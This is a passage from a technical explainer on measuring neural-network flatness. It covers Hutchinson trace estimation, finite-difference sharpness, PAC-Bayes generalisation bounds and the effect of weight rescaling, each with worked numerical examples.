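The average of $z_iz_j$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, so the average of $z^\top Hz=\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}z_iz_j$ is the trace of $H$. The product $Hz$ is the gradient of $g(w)^\top z$ with $z$ held fixed, where $g(w)$ is the gradient of the loss. Automatic differentiation can compute it by differentiating the loss twice, which takes roughly twice the computation of a gradient and doesn't require storing $H$. For the adaptive Hessian trace, each entry of $z$ is first multiplied by the corresponding weight.

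In the two-weight example, where $H$ has rows $(5,2)$ and $(2,2)$, the probe $z=(1,1)$ gives 11 and $z=(1,-1)$ gives 3. Their average is 7, which is the trace. The other two choices of sign repeat these values, so a single probe with entries of $\pm1$ is always off by 4.

Gaussian probes do worse here than probes with entries of $\pm1$. *Hutch++* (2020), a paper on trace estimation, shows that the estimate from one Gaussian probe has variance $2\|H\|_F^2$. The squared Frobenius norm $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of the entries of $H$, or equivalently of its eigenvalues. In the example, $\|H\|_F^2=37$, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{74}\approx8.6$. With entries of $\pm1$, every $z_i^2$ is exactly 1, so the diagonal adds no randomness and the variance falls to $2(\|H\|_F^2-\sum_iH_{ii}^2)$ (*Randomized Matrix-free Trace and Log-Determinant Estimators*, 2016). According to *Randomized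 Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020), no other probe with independent entries of variance 1 gives a lower variance. The gain over Gaussian probes is small, though, if most of the Frobenius norm comes from entries off the diagonal.

### How many probes are enough?

Suppose a network's Hessian has 10 eigenvalues of 10 and 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.01. Each group contributes 100 to the trace, for a total of 200. The squared Frobenius norm is $10\times10^2+10{,}000\times0.01^2=1001$, nearly all of it from the ten large eigenvalues. The variance of a trace estimate from one Gaussian probe is twice this, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2002}\approx45$, or about 22% of the trace. Averaging 100 probes divides the error by 10, to about 2.2%.

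Reducing the error by another factor of 10 would take 10,000 probes. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, therefore recommend the method for crude estimates, accurate to a few digits. Such estimates can be too crude for ranking networks. If two networks' traces each have an error of 2.2%, the difference between them has an error of about 3% of the trace, so networks whose traces differ by 3% may easily be ranked in the wrong order. Such mistakes tend to pull Kendall's τ towards zero.

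For a general matrix, *Dynamic Trace Estimation* (2021) reports that no known method beats this rate of improvement. The error can be smaller when the Hessian has a few large eigenvalues. The Hutch++ algorithm uses some of its products to find the directions of greatest curvature, adds up the curvature there exactly, and applies Hutchinson's estimator only to the rest. In the example, removing the ten large eigenvalues would reduce the squared Frobenius norm from 1001 to 1. With 100 Hessian-vector products in total, the error bound from Epperly and colleagues is about 0.13%, compared with 2.2% for the plain estimator. Hutch++ needs more memory, because this calculation stores 21 vectors as long as the list of weights. For a billion weights in single precision, they take 84 gigabytes. XTrace, a later method, uses every probe both to find the directions of greatest curvature and to estimate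 the rest, so the user doesn't have to decide how to divide the products between the two tasks.

### Noise in plus-minus pairs

Average sharpness can also serve as an estimate of the trace, after division by $\sigma^2/2$. Write the noise as $\sigma z$, and use each draw twice, once with each sign. The mean rise in loss over the pair, divided by $\sigma^2/2$, is

$$\frac{L(w+\sigma z)+L(w-\sigma z)-2L(w)}{\sigma^2}.$$

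This is the standard finite-difference formula for a second derivative along $z$, and it approaches $z^\top Hz$ as $\sigma$ shrinks. Paired noise is therefore Hutchinson's estimator with finite differences in place of derivatives, and for small $\sigma$ it has the same variance, $2\|H\|_F^2$ per Gaussian pair.

Without pairing, the gradient adds to the variance. Its contribution to average sharpness is zero, but a single draw contains the term $\sigma g^\top z$, which has variance $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. Dividing the rise by $\sigma^2/2$ multiplies its variance by $4/\sigma^4$. For a quadratic loss, the variance of one draw is then

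$$2\|H\|_F^2+\frac{4\|g\|^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The second term grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. Take the Hessian from the previous example and suppose training stopped with a gradient of length 0.1. The relative errors are:

| $\sigma$ | One unpaired draw | One pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 102% | 22% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000% | 22% |

However, a pair takes two forward passes, the same number as two unpaired draws. At $\sigma=0.01$, averaging two unpaired draws gives an error of 17%, which is better than the pair. For the same number of passes, pairing is more accurate only when the gradient term is the larger of the two, which here means $\sigma$ below about 0.0045. At an exact minimum of a quadratic loss, pairing wastes half the passes because both members of each pair give the same loss. During training, the gradient is usually far from zero, which is why Zhang, Li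 and Ju (2023) use pairs in a training algorithm in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*.

### Rounding error

Pairing doesn't remove rounding error, which also grows as $\sigma$ shrinks because the estimate depends on the difference between nearly equal losses. With a trace of 200, the average rise is $100\sigma^2$, or $10^{-4}$ at $\sigma=10^{-3}$ and $10^{-8}$ at $\sigma=10^{-5}$. Suppose rounding changes each computed loss by about $10^{-7}$, which is plausible in single precision. The error is about 0.1% of the rise at $\sigma=10^{-3}$, 10% at $10^{-4}$ and ten times the rise at $10^{-5}$. More draws may not help, because the same error in $L(w)$ enters every difference.

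With low-precision weights, rounding becomes a problem at much larger $\sigma$. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in deep learning, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. If the noise has $\sigma=0.001$ and the sum is rounded back to bfloat16, about 95% of the weights in that range don't change. Hessian-vector products avoid subtracting nearly equal losses, so they are safer for estimating the trace. For average sharpness at a moderate $\sigma$, the rise in loss is usually large enough that rounding doesn't matter.

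### Fixing the noise or fixing the rise

One convention fixes $\sigma$ for all networks and compares the rises in loss. Another fixes the rise and searches for the $\sigma$ that produces it, so a flatter network is one with a larger $\sigma$. Bisla and colleagues, following Jiang and colleagues, describe such a search with a target rise of 0.1. The algorithm starts with a lower and an upper limit for $\sigma$ and estimates average sharpness at the midpoint. If the rise is too small, it moves the lower limit to the midpoint, and if the rise is too large, it moves the upper limit there. It repeats this until the rise is within a set tolerance of the target.

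For a quadratic loss the conventions agree. A target rise $c$ gives $1/\sigma^2=\operatorname{tr}(H)/(2c)$, so ranking networks by $1/\sigma^2$ is the same as ranking them by the trace. For other losses, the choice of target matters in the same way as the choice of $\sigma$. Recall the one-weight networks A and B, whose average sharpness was $\sigma^2/2+3\sigma^4$ and $\sigma^2$:

| Target rise | $\sigma$ for A | $\sigma$ for B | Flatter network |
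|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.32 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.55 | B |

Fixing the rise helps when networks differ greatly in size or in the scale of their weights. A single $\sigma$ might barely affect one network and reduce another to guessing, after which adding more noise is uninformative. The search avoids both extremes, but it measures each network at a different distance from its trained weights. It also takes more computation, since ten steps with 100 draws each require 1,000 passes over the data. Finally, it assumes that the loss always rises with more noise, which can be false, as in the ReLU example with negative average sharpness.

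Bisla and colleagues trained their networks to a loss of about 0.01, so noise that raises the loss by the target of 0.1 makes it about eleven times as high. They chose $\sigma=0.01$ for their fixed-noise measure to be consistent with this target.

### Batch normalisation and the choice of data

A batch normalisation layer subtracts the mean of each signal and divides by its standard deviation. In training mode it computes both from the current batch of examples, and in evaluation mode it uses averages stored during training. The loss is therefore a different function of the weights in each mode, with a different Hessian.

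When a positive weight $w$ multiplies an input before a batch normalisation layer, doubling $w$ in training mode doubles both the signal and its standard deviation, so the output stays the same and $w$ adds nothing to the trace. In evaluation mode the stored standard deviation does not change, so doubling $w$ changes the output and generally the loss. Sharpness measured with weight noise in evaluation mode therefore also includes the effect of the mismatch between the noisy weights and the stored averages. Training mode avoids this mismatch, but each example's loss depends on the other examples in its batch, so the result can change with the batch size. A sharpness value for a network with batch normalisation is hard to interpret unless the paper reports which mode was used.

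Using only part of the training data saves time but adds another sampling error. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) computes Hessian statistics from 200 samples in some of its experiments. That may be enough for the small networks it studies, but it can be far too few for a well-trained classifier, because a few difficult examples may supply most of the curvature. With two classes, an example's contribution to the Gauss-Newton trace is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right class. This product is 0.09 at $p=0.9$ and 0.0001 at $p=0.9999$. If 1% of the examples are at 0.9, the rest are at 0.9999, and they are otherwise alike, that 1% supplies 90% of the trace. A random sample of 200 contains two of these difficult examples on average, and none 13% of the time. The relative error from sampling the data is about 63%, and using more probes does not reduce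 it.

Drawing a new batch for each probe reduces both errors together. For average sharpness, the noisy and original losses must be computed on the same examples, because the difference between batches can otherwise be much larger than the effect of the noise. In one experiment, *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* evaluates the Hessian on a test set of 1,000 examples, which gives the curvature of the test loss rather than the training loss.

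### Traces from a limited number of eigenvalues

Some studies estimate the trace from a limited number of eigenvalues. If these are the largest ones, their sum can miss much of the trace. In the example with a trace of 200, the 100 largest eigenvalues add up to 100.9, about half the total. This can change how networks rank, because there is no reason to expect the missing fraction to be the same for every network.

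Bisla and colleagues computed 100 eigenvalues with stochastic Lanczos quadrature and estimated the trace from them. This method starts from a random vector and produces approximate eigenvalues, each with a weight that reflects its share of the spectrum. The weighted sum, multiplied by the number of network parameters, is a valid Hutchinson estimate of the trace, but the unweighted sum is not. They do not specify which sum they used, so there is some doubt about what their trace results measure.

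### Exact formulas

For some networks, sampling over probes is unnecessary. Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, give an exact formula for ReLU classifiers trained on cross-entropy. In a plain ReLU network the trace equals the Gauss-Newton trace, which for one example is

$$\sum_l p_l\,\|\nabla_w o_l\|^2-\Big\|\sum_l p_l\nabla_w o_l\Big\|^2,$$

where $o_l$ is the score of class $l$ and $p_l$ its predicted probability. (The formula as printed in the paper lacks the squares.) It measures how much the gradients of the class scores differ from one another, with more weight on the likelier classes. For 1,000 examples, the method took 0.021 seconds on a fully connected network, against 12.23 seconds for direct differentiation, and 0.334 seconds against 21.22 on a convolutional one. The number of backward passes is one more than the number of classes, so with 1,000 classes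 it would need about 1,001, and Hutchinson's estimator with 100 probes would probably be cheaper.

In the last layer the formula becomes simpler still. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, consider image networks whose final convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, which averages each output over all positions in the image, and then into class probabilities. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every small patch of its input. After pooling, each class score is just the product of that class's weights with the average patch $\bar\phi$. The scores are linear in the weights, so the trace for one example is exactly

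$$\Big(\sum_l p_l(1-p_l)\Big)\,\|\bar\phi\|^2 .$$

With two classes at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and $\|\bar\phi\|^2=50$, this is $0.18\times50=9$. Averaging over examples gives the trace for the layer.

Taleghani and colleagues checked the formula on single layers with small random inputs. In the largest test, with 150 inputs, 140 filters and 3,780 weights, the trace was about 6.75. Their formula differed from automatic differentiation by less than 0.00001 and took 0.023 seconds. Hutchinson's estimator with 500 probes was off by 0.009 and took 3.3 seconds. Exact calculation by direct automatic differentiation took 1.4 seconds, so it was also faster than Hutchinson's estimator at this size.

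The formula covers only one layer. The Hessian trace of the whole network also includes the curvature of every earlier layer, and Taleghani and colleagues leave closed forms for those layers as an open problem.

Their tests against the generalisation gap used a related measure instead of the trace itself, multiplying each class's term by the squared length of its filter. Across 84 ResNet-18 image classifiers, this measure's Spearman correlation (another rank correlation, from −1 to 1) with the gap in loss was 0.76. For two other convolutional designs, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, it was 0.44 and 0.12. The ResNet result pools networks trained with two optimisers, one of which tended to produce both sharper networks and larger gaps, so part of the correlation may reflect the choice of optimiser.

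## Why might either quantity bear on generalisation?

Two arguments link average sharpness and the Hessian trace to the generalisation gap. One is informal and treats the test loss as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. The other is a PAC-Bayes bound, a theorem in which average sharpness appears as a term. Both give a reason to expect flat networks to generalise well, but neither implies that the sharper of two networks has the larger gap.

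### The test loss as a shifted copy of the training loss

Training and test examples come from the same source, so the two losses should have similar shapes as functions of the weights, with minima in slightly different places. A network at a minimum of the training loss is then a little to one side of a minimum of the test loss. In a narrow valley this small displacement raises the loss a lot, and in a wide valley it raises it only a little. Keskar and colleagues drew this as a conceptual sketch, and *ZENITH* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, writes it out. If the test loss at the trained weights $w$ equals the training loss at $w+\Delta$, and $w$ is a minimum of the training loss, then

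$$\text{generalisation gap} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta .$$

In the two-weight example, a shift of length 0.1 gives a gap between 0.005 and 0.03, depending on its direction. *ZENITH* assumes the worst direction, which gives the top eigenvalue. If the shift is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected gap depends on the trace instead. It is 0.0175, which is the average sharpness on a sphere of radius 0.1.

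Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, need only the weaker assumption that each minimum of the training loss has a minimum of the test loss nearby. They expand the test loss around that second minimum. The test loss of the trained network is then the lowest nearby test loss plus half the curvature of the test loss along the line between the two minima, times the squared distance between them. Only the curvature in this direction matters, but nobody knows the direction during training, so they argue for lowering the curvature in every direction. In their experiments on two image networks, the formula predicted the measured test loss well.

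One weakness of the argument is that the shift may depend on the curvature. Suppose a network has one weight, both losses have second derivative $h$, and the test loss has a slope of 0.1 at the trained weight. The minimum of the test loss is then $0.1/h$ away, and the trained network's extra test loss is $\tfrac12h(0.1/h)^2=0.005/h$. This is 0.005 for $h=1$ but only 0.00125 for $h=4$, so the sharper network does better. Flatness therefore helps if the shift is the same for all networks, but hurts if the slope is the same instead. *Flatness After All?* (2025) notes a similar conflict with the design of statistical experiments, where a standard criterion favours a small trace of the inverse Hessian, and therefore a sharp minimum.

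Bradley and colleagues found that the shift did vary. Higher ratios of learning rate to batch size gave flatter networks. In VGG16, the flatter networks had longer shifts, but the curvature fell by enough to outweigh this. In the other architecture, a small ResNet, the flatter networks had shorter shifts.

*ZENITH* also assumes that the training loss and the population loss have about the same Hessian, which can be badly wrong. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) found Hessian traces orders of magnitude larger on the wider population of examples than on the training data. This is likely because confident, correct predictions add little curvature and are more common on the training set.

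### A PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory doesn't need to guess the shift, because it studies a network whose weights we deliberately make random. It uses two probability distributions over weights. The prior $P$ must be fixed before anyone sees the training data. The posterior $Q$ can depend on the data in any way. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $n$ training examples, the version that Cheng and colleagues give is

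$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[L_{\text{test}}(v)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[L(v)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The left side is the average loss on new examples for a network drawn from $Q$, and the first term on the right is its average training loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set, the inequality holds for every $Q$ at once. With $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is about 9.

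The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. It is the average, over draws from $Q$, of the natural logarithm of $Q$'s density divided by $P$'s. Suppose $P$ spreads its probability over a finite list of networks and $Q$ always picks the same one. The divergence is then the logarithm of one over the probability that $P$ gave to that network, so a prior probability of one in a million gives a divergence of about 13.8. Converted to bits, this is the length of the message that identifies the network in a code based on $P$, which connects the bound to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description-length argument. For continuous weights, a $Q$ that always picks the same exact weights would have infinite divergence from any smooth $P$, so $Q$ must include noise in the weights for the bound to be finite.

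To bring in average sharpness, let $Q$ be Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ around the trained weights $w$. Let $P$ be the same noise around a starting point $w_0$, such as the random initial weights or a pretrained network. The average training loss under $Q$ is, by definition, $L(w)+S_\sigma(w)$. For a draw $w+\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the ratio of densities is

$$\frac{\|w+\varepsilon-w_0\|^2-\|\varepsilon\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2+2\,\varepsilon^\top(w-w_0)}{2\sigma^2}.$$

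The noise has mean zero, so the last term averages out, and the divergence is the squared distance from the starting point divided by $2\sigma^2$. The bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[L_{\text{test}}(w+\varepsilon)] \le L(w)+S_\sigma(w)+\sqrt{\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2/(2\sigma^2)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Neyshabur and colleagues put the starting point at zero, so their version has the squared length of the weights in place of the distance.

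Average sharpness appears in the theorem exactly, for any $\sigma$, while the trace appears only if we approximate $S_\sigma$ by $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$. The theorem also requires a loss between 0 and 1, which suits average sharpness better than the trace. The error rate meets this requirement, but it changes in jumps as the weights change, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists. Cross-entropy has a useful Hessian but no upper limit, so we have to cap it before applying the theorem.

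### Choosing the noise scale

More noise increases average sharpness but lowers the cost of distance. Take a network with a trace of 200 that has moved a distance of 1 from its starting point, with 50,000 training examples. Leaving out the small logarithmic term, the bound allows the following:

| $\sigma$ | Average sharpness, $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$ | Distance term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
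| 0.0100 | 0.010 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| 0.0224 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 0.0500 | 0.250 | 0.045 | 0.295 |

The middle row is the best choice. In general, for a distance $r$, the lowest sum is

$$\frac32\left(\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)\,r^2}{4n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The trace and the distance therefore enter as the product $\operatorname{tr}(H)\,r^2$. A flatter network tolerates more noise, and more noise reduces how much the distance adds to the bound. A network with twice the trace is sharper, but if it has moved only half as far, its bound is smaller, at 0.119 instead of 0.150.

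Strictly, one cannot choose the best $\sigma$ after measuring the trace, because $\sigma$ is part of the prior. The usual remedy is to list candidate values in advance and make the bound hold for all of them at once. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) searches fewer than 20,000 values, which adds at most $\ln 20{,}000\approx9.9$ to the logarithm. With the example's divergence of 1,000, this raises the distance term by only half a percent.

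The best $\sigma$ can be too large for the trace to approximate average sharpness well. With a million weights, noise with $\sigma = 0.0224$ moves the network a distance of about 22, whereas training moved it only 1. The bound still holds with average sharpness at that $\sigma$, but not necessarily with the trace. The theorem also does not give a single noise scale for comparing networks, because each network has its own best $\sigma$.

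### From the noisy network to the trained one

The bound covers a network with random weights, while people use the trained network without noise. Write $S^{\text{test}}_\sigma$ for the average rise in the test loss under the same noise. By definition,

$$L_{\text{test}}(w)-L(w)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{test}}(w+\varepsilon)-L(w+\varepsilon)]}_{\text{gap of the noisy network}}+S_\sigma(w)-S^{\text{test}}_\sigma(w).$$

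PAC-Bayes bounds the noisy network's gap using only the distance term. If noise raises the test loss on average, then $S^{\text{test}}_\sigma$ is positive, and dropping it gives a valid bound on the trained network's gap that includes average sharpness. But the dropped term may be as large as what remains. If noise raises the training and test losses equally, the two sharpness terms cancel, and sharpness does not widen the gap.

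Zhang and colleagues keep both terms in their bound for fine-tuned networks. Their theorem is

$$L_{\text{test}}(w)\le(1+\epsilon)L(w)+(1+\epsilon)\sqrt{\frac{C\alpha r^2}{n}}+O\!\left(n^{-3/4}\ln\tfrac1\delta\right)$$

for any small $\epsilon$. It assumes that the loss lies between 0 and $C$, that the weights lie within a distance $r$ of the pretrained ones, and that the Hessian changes at a limited rate. The number $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the trace for every allowed setting of the weights and every single example, including unseen ones.

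Zhang and colleagues get a square root instead of the cube root above because they start from a version of PAC-Bayes in which the divergence is not under a root. That version multiplies the noisy training loss by $1/\beta$, for some fixed $\beta$ slightly below 1. The training and test traces then almost cancel, leaving a term proportional to $(1-\beta)\alpha\sigma^2$. The distance contributes a term proportional to $Cr^2/((1-\beta)n\sigma^2)$. Balancing the two terms gives the square root of their product, in which both $\sigma$ and $1-\beta$ cancel. *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) also arrives at the trace times a squared length under a root, but uses the length of the weights.

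The cancellation requires the training and test traces to agree, and the proof puts a bound on their difference into the remainder. The notation $O(n^{-3/4})$ treats the number of weights $p$ as a constant, but one of the hidden terms grows in proportion to $p$. For that term to be smaller than the main one, $n$ would have to exceed $4p^2$, which is four trillion examples for a million weights. The true difference between the traces may be much smaller than the proof allows, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

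Zhang and colleagues say that their bound, computed from measured traces, matches the scale of the gaps they observe. But a measured trace is an average at one setting of the weights, while $\alpha$ is a maximum over all settings. Even with measured traces, the bound is informative only when the distance $r$ is short. Their ordinary fine-tuned image network had a trace of 4,128 on CIFAR-10, with 45,000 training images, and 28,607 on a set of 1,396 retina images. With $C=1$, the main term exceeds 1, making the bound uninformative, once $r$ passes 3.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.22 for the retina images.

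### Unequal noise and a bound for transformers

The trace appears in these bounds partly because every weight gets the same amount of noise. *Identifying Generalization Properties in Neural Networks* (Wang, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) gives an earlier bound that lets the noise differ between weights. It assumes that the training loss is convex near the trained weights and that its Hessian changes at a limited rate there. The noise that minimises the bound is then smaller on weights with more curvature. With this noise, the bound depends roughly on the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's diagonal entries, with corrections for how fast the curvature changes. Diagonal entries of 5 and 2 give the same trace as 6.5 and 0.5, but the second pair has a smaller product and so gets the lower bound.

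This bound also guarantees little for large networks. Even with the best choice of noise, it contains the square root of the ratio of weights to examples, so it exceeds 1 whenever there are more weights than examples. Wang and colleagues used the bound to build a measure for ranking networks, a step they describe as heuristic.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive a generalisation bound without knowing the learned weights. They study functions of $T$ bits that are sums of $\omega$ parity terms, each of which depends on whether the number of 1s among $D$ chosen bits is even. They construct by hand a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that computes the function exactly, and show that its Hessian trace is at most of order $\omega D^3$. They then assume that training finds a network that fits the data perfectly,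 with weights no larger than those of the hand-built network and a trace, averaged over noise, no higher. Under this assumption, the hand-built network's weight sizes and trace give a bound for the learned network.

They tested the predictions by training transformers on 8,192 examples, with $D$ from 1 to 5 and $\omega$ up to 20. The generalisation gap grew faster than linearly with $D$, and faster still when $\omega$ was large, which is consistent with the bound. The learned networks had traces and weight norms about a hundred times lower than the hand-built ones, which supports the main assumption. But because these experiments compare easy functions with hard ones, rather than sharp and flat networks trained on the same function, they give little evidence about whether sharpness itself affects generalisation.

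The guarantee is also much weaker than one might expect from the experiments. For one class of functions of 20 bits, the fully proved bound needs about two billion examples to become informative, although there are only about a million different 20-bit inputs. Lintilhac and Shaikh get an informative bound at 8,192 examples, but only by replacing part of the proof with a measurement of how noise affects the hand-built network.

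### Why a bound does not rank networks

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves an upper bound on the generalisation gap that increases with its measure of sharpness, and concludes that "flatter minima generalize better", but the bound does not imply this. Suppose it limits one network's gap to 0.15 and a sharper network's gap to 0.30. The true gaps could still be 0.10 and 0.02, in which case the sharper network generalises better. To conclude that sharper networks do worse, we would need either a lower bound on the gap that rises with sharpness or evidence that the upper bound is about equally loose for every network, and PAC-Bayes provides neither.

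An untrained network can be sharp and still have a small generalisation gap. If $w=w_0$, the divergence is zero, and with 50,000 examples the bound limits the noisy network's gap to about 0.01, however sharp it is. Training and test examples are equally new to such a network. The bound therefore relates sharpness to generalisation only in combination with the distance from $w_0$. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) adds that reparametrising a network can reverse a ranking by flatness.

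Neyshabur and colleagues found that both terms were needed in practice. Among their smaller networks, those trained on random labels had lower worst-case sharpness than those trained on true labels, although they had learned nothing general. When they plotted average sharpness against the divergence for a range of noise scales, the curves for networks trained on true labels were clearly lower. At an average sharpness of 0.05, for example, the networks trained on random labels had the larger divergence. The same plots did not explain why very wide networks kept improving on a digit-recognition task.

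Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, produced sharp networks that generalise well by training on more data. They trained some networks on a small part of an image dataset and others on much more of it, then compared the flatness of all of them using the training loss on the small part. They measured flatness as the volume of the region around the weights where this loss stays below 0.1, which they estimated by moving in 500 random directions. The networks trained only on the small part were the flattest and had the worst test accuracy. PAC-Bayes bounds hold for every posterior, including one that used extra data, so they also hold for the sharper networks, but they don't reflect how well those networks generalise.

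Fan and colleagues also trained networks on the small part plus extra examples with wrong labels. These networks were also usually sharper, but they generalised poorly. When only the batch size varied, flatter networks had better test accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues had found. Whether flatter networks generalise better therefore seems to depend on what made the networks differ.

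## What happens to each measure when the weights are rescaled?

In many networks, we can multiply some weights by a number and divide others by the same number without changing any output. The generalisation gap stays the same, but the Hessian trace and average sharpness with fixed noise can grow without limit. Adaptive noise makes average sharpness invariant to these rescalings, but not to every change of weights that preserves the function.

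### One function, many traces

For any positive $\alpha$, a ReLU satisfies $\max(0,\alpha x)=\alpha\max(0,x)$. Multiplying the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network by $\alpha$ therefore multiplies the hidden signals by $\alpha$, and dividing the second layer by $\alpha$ restores the original outputs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* uses this transformation to show that a network can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing how well it generalises.

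After the transformation, a step of fixed length in the first layer has $1/\alpha$ of its former effect, because the weights there are $\alpha$ times as large. The second derivatives for that layer shrink by $\alpha^2$, and those for the second layer grow by $\alpha^2$. If the two layers contributed $T_1$ and $T_2$ to the trace, the new trace is

$$\frac{T_1}{\alpha^2}+\alpha^2T_2 .$$

With 10 from each layer and $\alpha=10$, the trace goes from 20 to $0.1+1000$, or about 1,000.

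Average sharpness changes in the same way. Take a network with one hidden unit, an incoming weight $a$, an outgoing weight $b$, and the training loss $L=5(ab-1)^2$ for positive $a$. Every pair with $ab=1$ fits the data perfectly, and the Hessian's diagonal entries there are $10b^2$ and $10a^2$. Gaussian noise on both weights gives an average sharpness of

$$5\sigma^2(a^2+b^2)+5\sigma^4,$$

apart from the tiny chance that $a$ turns negative. At $\sigma=0.1$ this is 0.1005 for $a=b=1$ and 5.001 for $a=10$, $b=0.1$, although the two networks compute the same function.

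This transformation can make any such network arbitrarily sharp, but the new trace is never below $2\sqrt{T_1T_2}$. That limit is 20 in the example, so the original network was already the flattest that this transformation can produce. Normalisation removes the limit when it cancels the scale of a weight vector, because we can then make that vector as long as we like without shrinking any other weights, and its curvature falls towards zero.

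Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. For worst-case sharpness, we can rescale the weights so that the first layer has length $\rho$. The allowed changes then include setting the whole layer to zero, which leaves a network with the same output for every input. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's flat region has infinite volume around every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so all those minima are equally flat by this definition.

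The paper's second argument is that the Hessian trace depends on the choice of variables. Suppose we store a weight $w$ as its cube root $v$, so that $w=v^3$. At a minimum with $w=1$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to $v$ is nine times the one with respect to $w$, although the network's predictions are unchanged. A value of the trace therefore has meaning only for a stated choice of variables.

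### Does this matter for trained networks?

In practice, nobody rescales a trained network by multiplying a layer by 10. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) similarly argues that the counterexamples are constructed, while sharpness and test error seem strongly correlated among the minima that training finds.

This is a fair answer to the claim that sharpness can never be informative, but much smaller imbalances can still change a ranking. With $\alpha=1.5$, the trace in the example rises by about a third, from 20 to 26.9. Training settings may well produce imbalances of this size. For instance, among all rescaled versions of a network, $\|W_1\|^2+\|W_2\|^2$ is smallest when the layers have equal length, so weight decay favours that balance. Two networks trained with different weight decay could differ in trace partly because their layers are balanced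 differently.

Lintilhac and Shaikh offer another defence based on the PAC-Bayes bound, which combines sharpness with the size of the weights. They argue that this combination is more robust than sharpness alone because rescalings that reduce one often increase the other. But both can rise together, as in the one-unit example, where going from $a=b=1$ to $a=10$, $b=0.1$ multiplies the trace and the squared length of the weights by 50 each. The simplified bound from the previous section grows as the cube root of their product, so if the prior is centred at zero, the bound becomes about 14 times as large. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, attribute the problem to using Gaussian noise with the same variance for every weight, which is a poor assumption when layers have different scales.

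### Noise in proportion to the weights

Adaptive noise changes each weight $w_i$ to $w_i(1+\sigma z_i)$, where the $z_i$ are independent standard Gaussians. By the second-order expansion, average sharpness is about $\sigma^2/2$ times the adaptive Hessian trace, $\sum_i w_i^2H_{ii}$. A rescaling that multiplies each $w_i$ by $c_i$ without changing the function multiplies $w_i^2$ by $c_i^2$ and divides $H_{ii}$ by $c_i^2$, so each term of the sum stays the same. In the one-unit example, the adaptive trace is $a^2\cdot10b^2+b^2\cdot10a^2=20$ for every pair with $ab=1$.

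Rescaling also leaves adaptive average sharpness unchanged at large $\sigma$, where the expansion may fail. Adding noise to the rescaled network gives weights $c_iw_i(1+\sigma z_i)$, which are the same weights we get by rescaling the original noisy network. The two noisy networks have the same loss for every draw of the noise, and therefore the same average loss. At $\sigma=0.1$, both networks in the example have an adaptive average sharpness of 0.1005. Andriushchenko and colleagues give this argument for both average and worst-case sharpness, following a 2021 proposal by Kwon and colleagues for the worst case.

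Two kinds of rescaling leave the output of a ResNet, a common type of image network, unchanged. We can multiply the weights of a convolutional layer by a positive number if batch normalisation follows it. We can also multiply the scale and shift of a batch normalisation layer by a positive number and divide the weights of the next convolution by the same number, since only a ReLU lies between them. Average sharpness measured with adaptive noise stays the same under both rescalings.

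In a vision transformer, adaptive noise accounts for rescalings between a normalisation layer and the linear layer after it, and between the query and key weights in attention. Andriushchenko and colleagues also list the two linear layers on either side of a GELU, but rescaling those layers preserves the network's function only approximately. For an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84, but doubling the input and halving the output gives 0.98.

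### Changes that adaptive noise does not cover

Attention computes how strongly each part of a transformer's input affects the others from the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, $W_QW_K^\top$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_Q$ with $W_QA$ and $W_K^\top$ with $A^{-1}W_K^\top$ leaves this product unchanged. Adaptive noise accounts only for those $A$ that rescale or reorder individual columns. da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that this gap explains why adaptive sharpness has predicted generalisation poorly in transformers.

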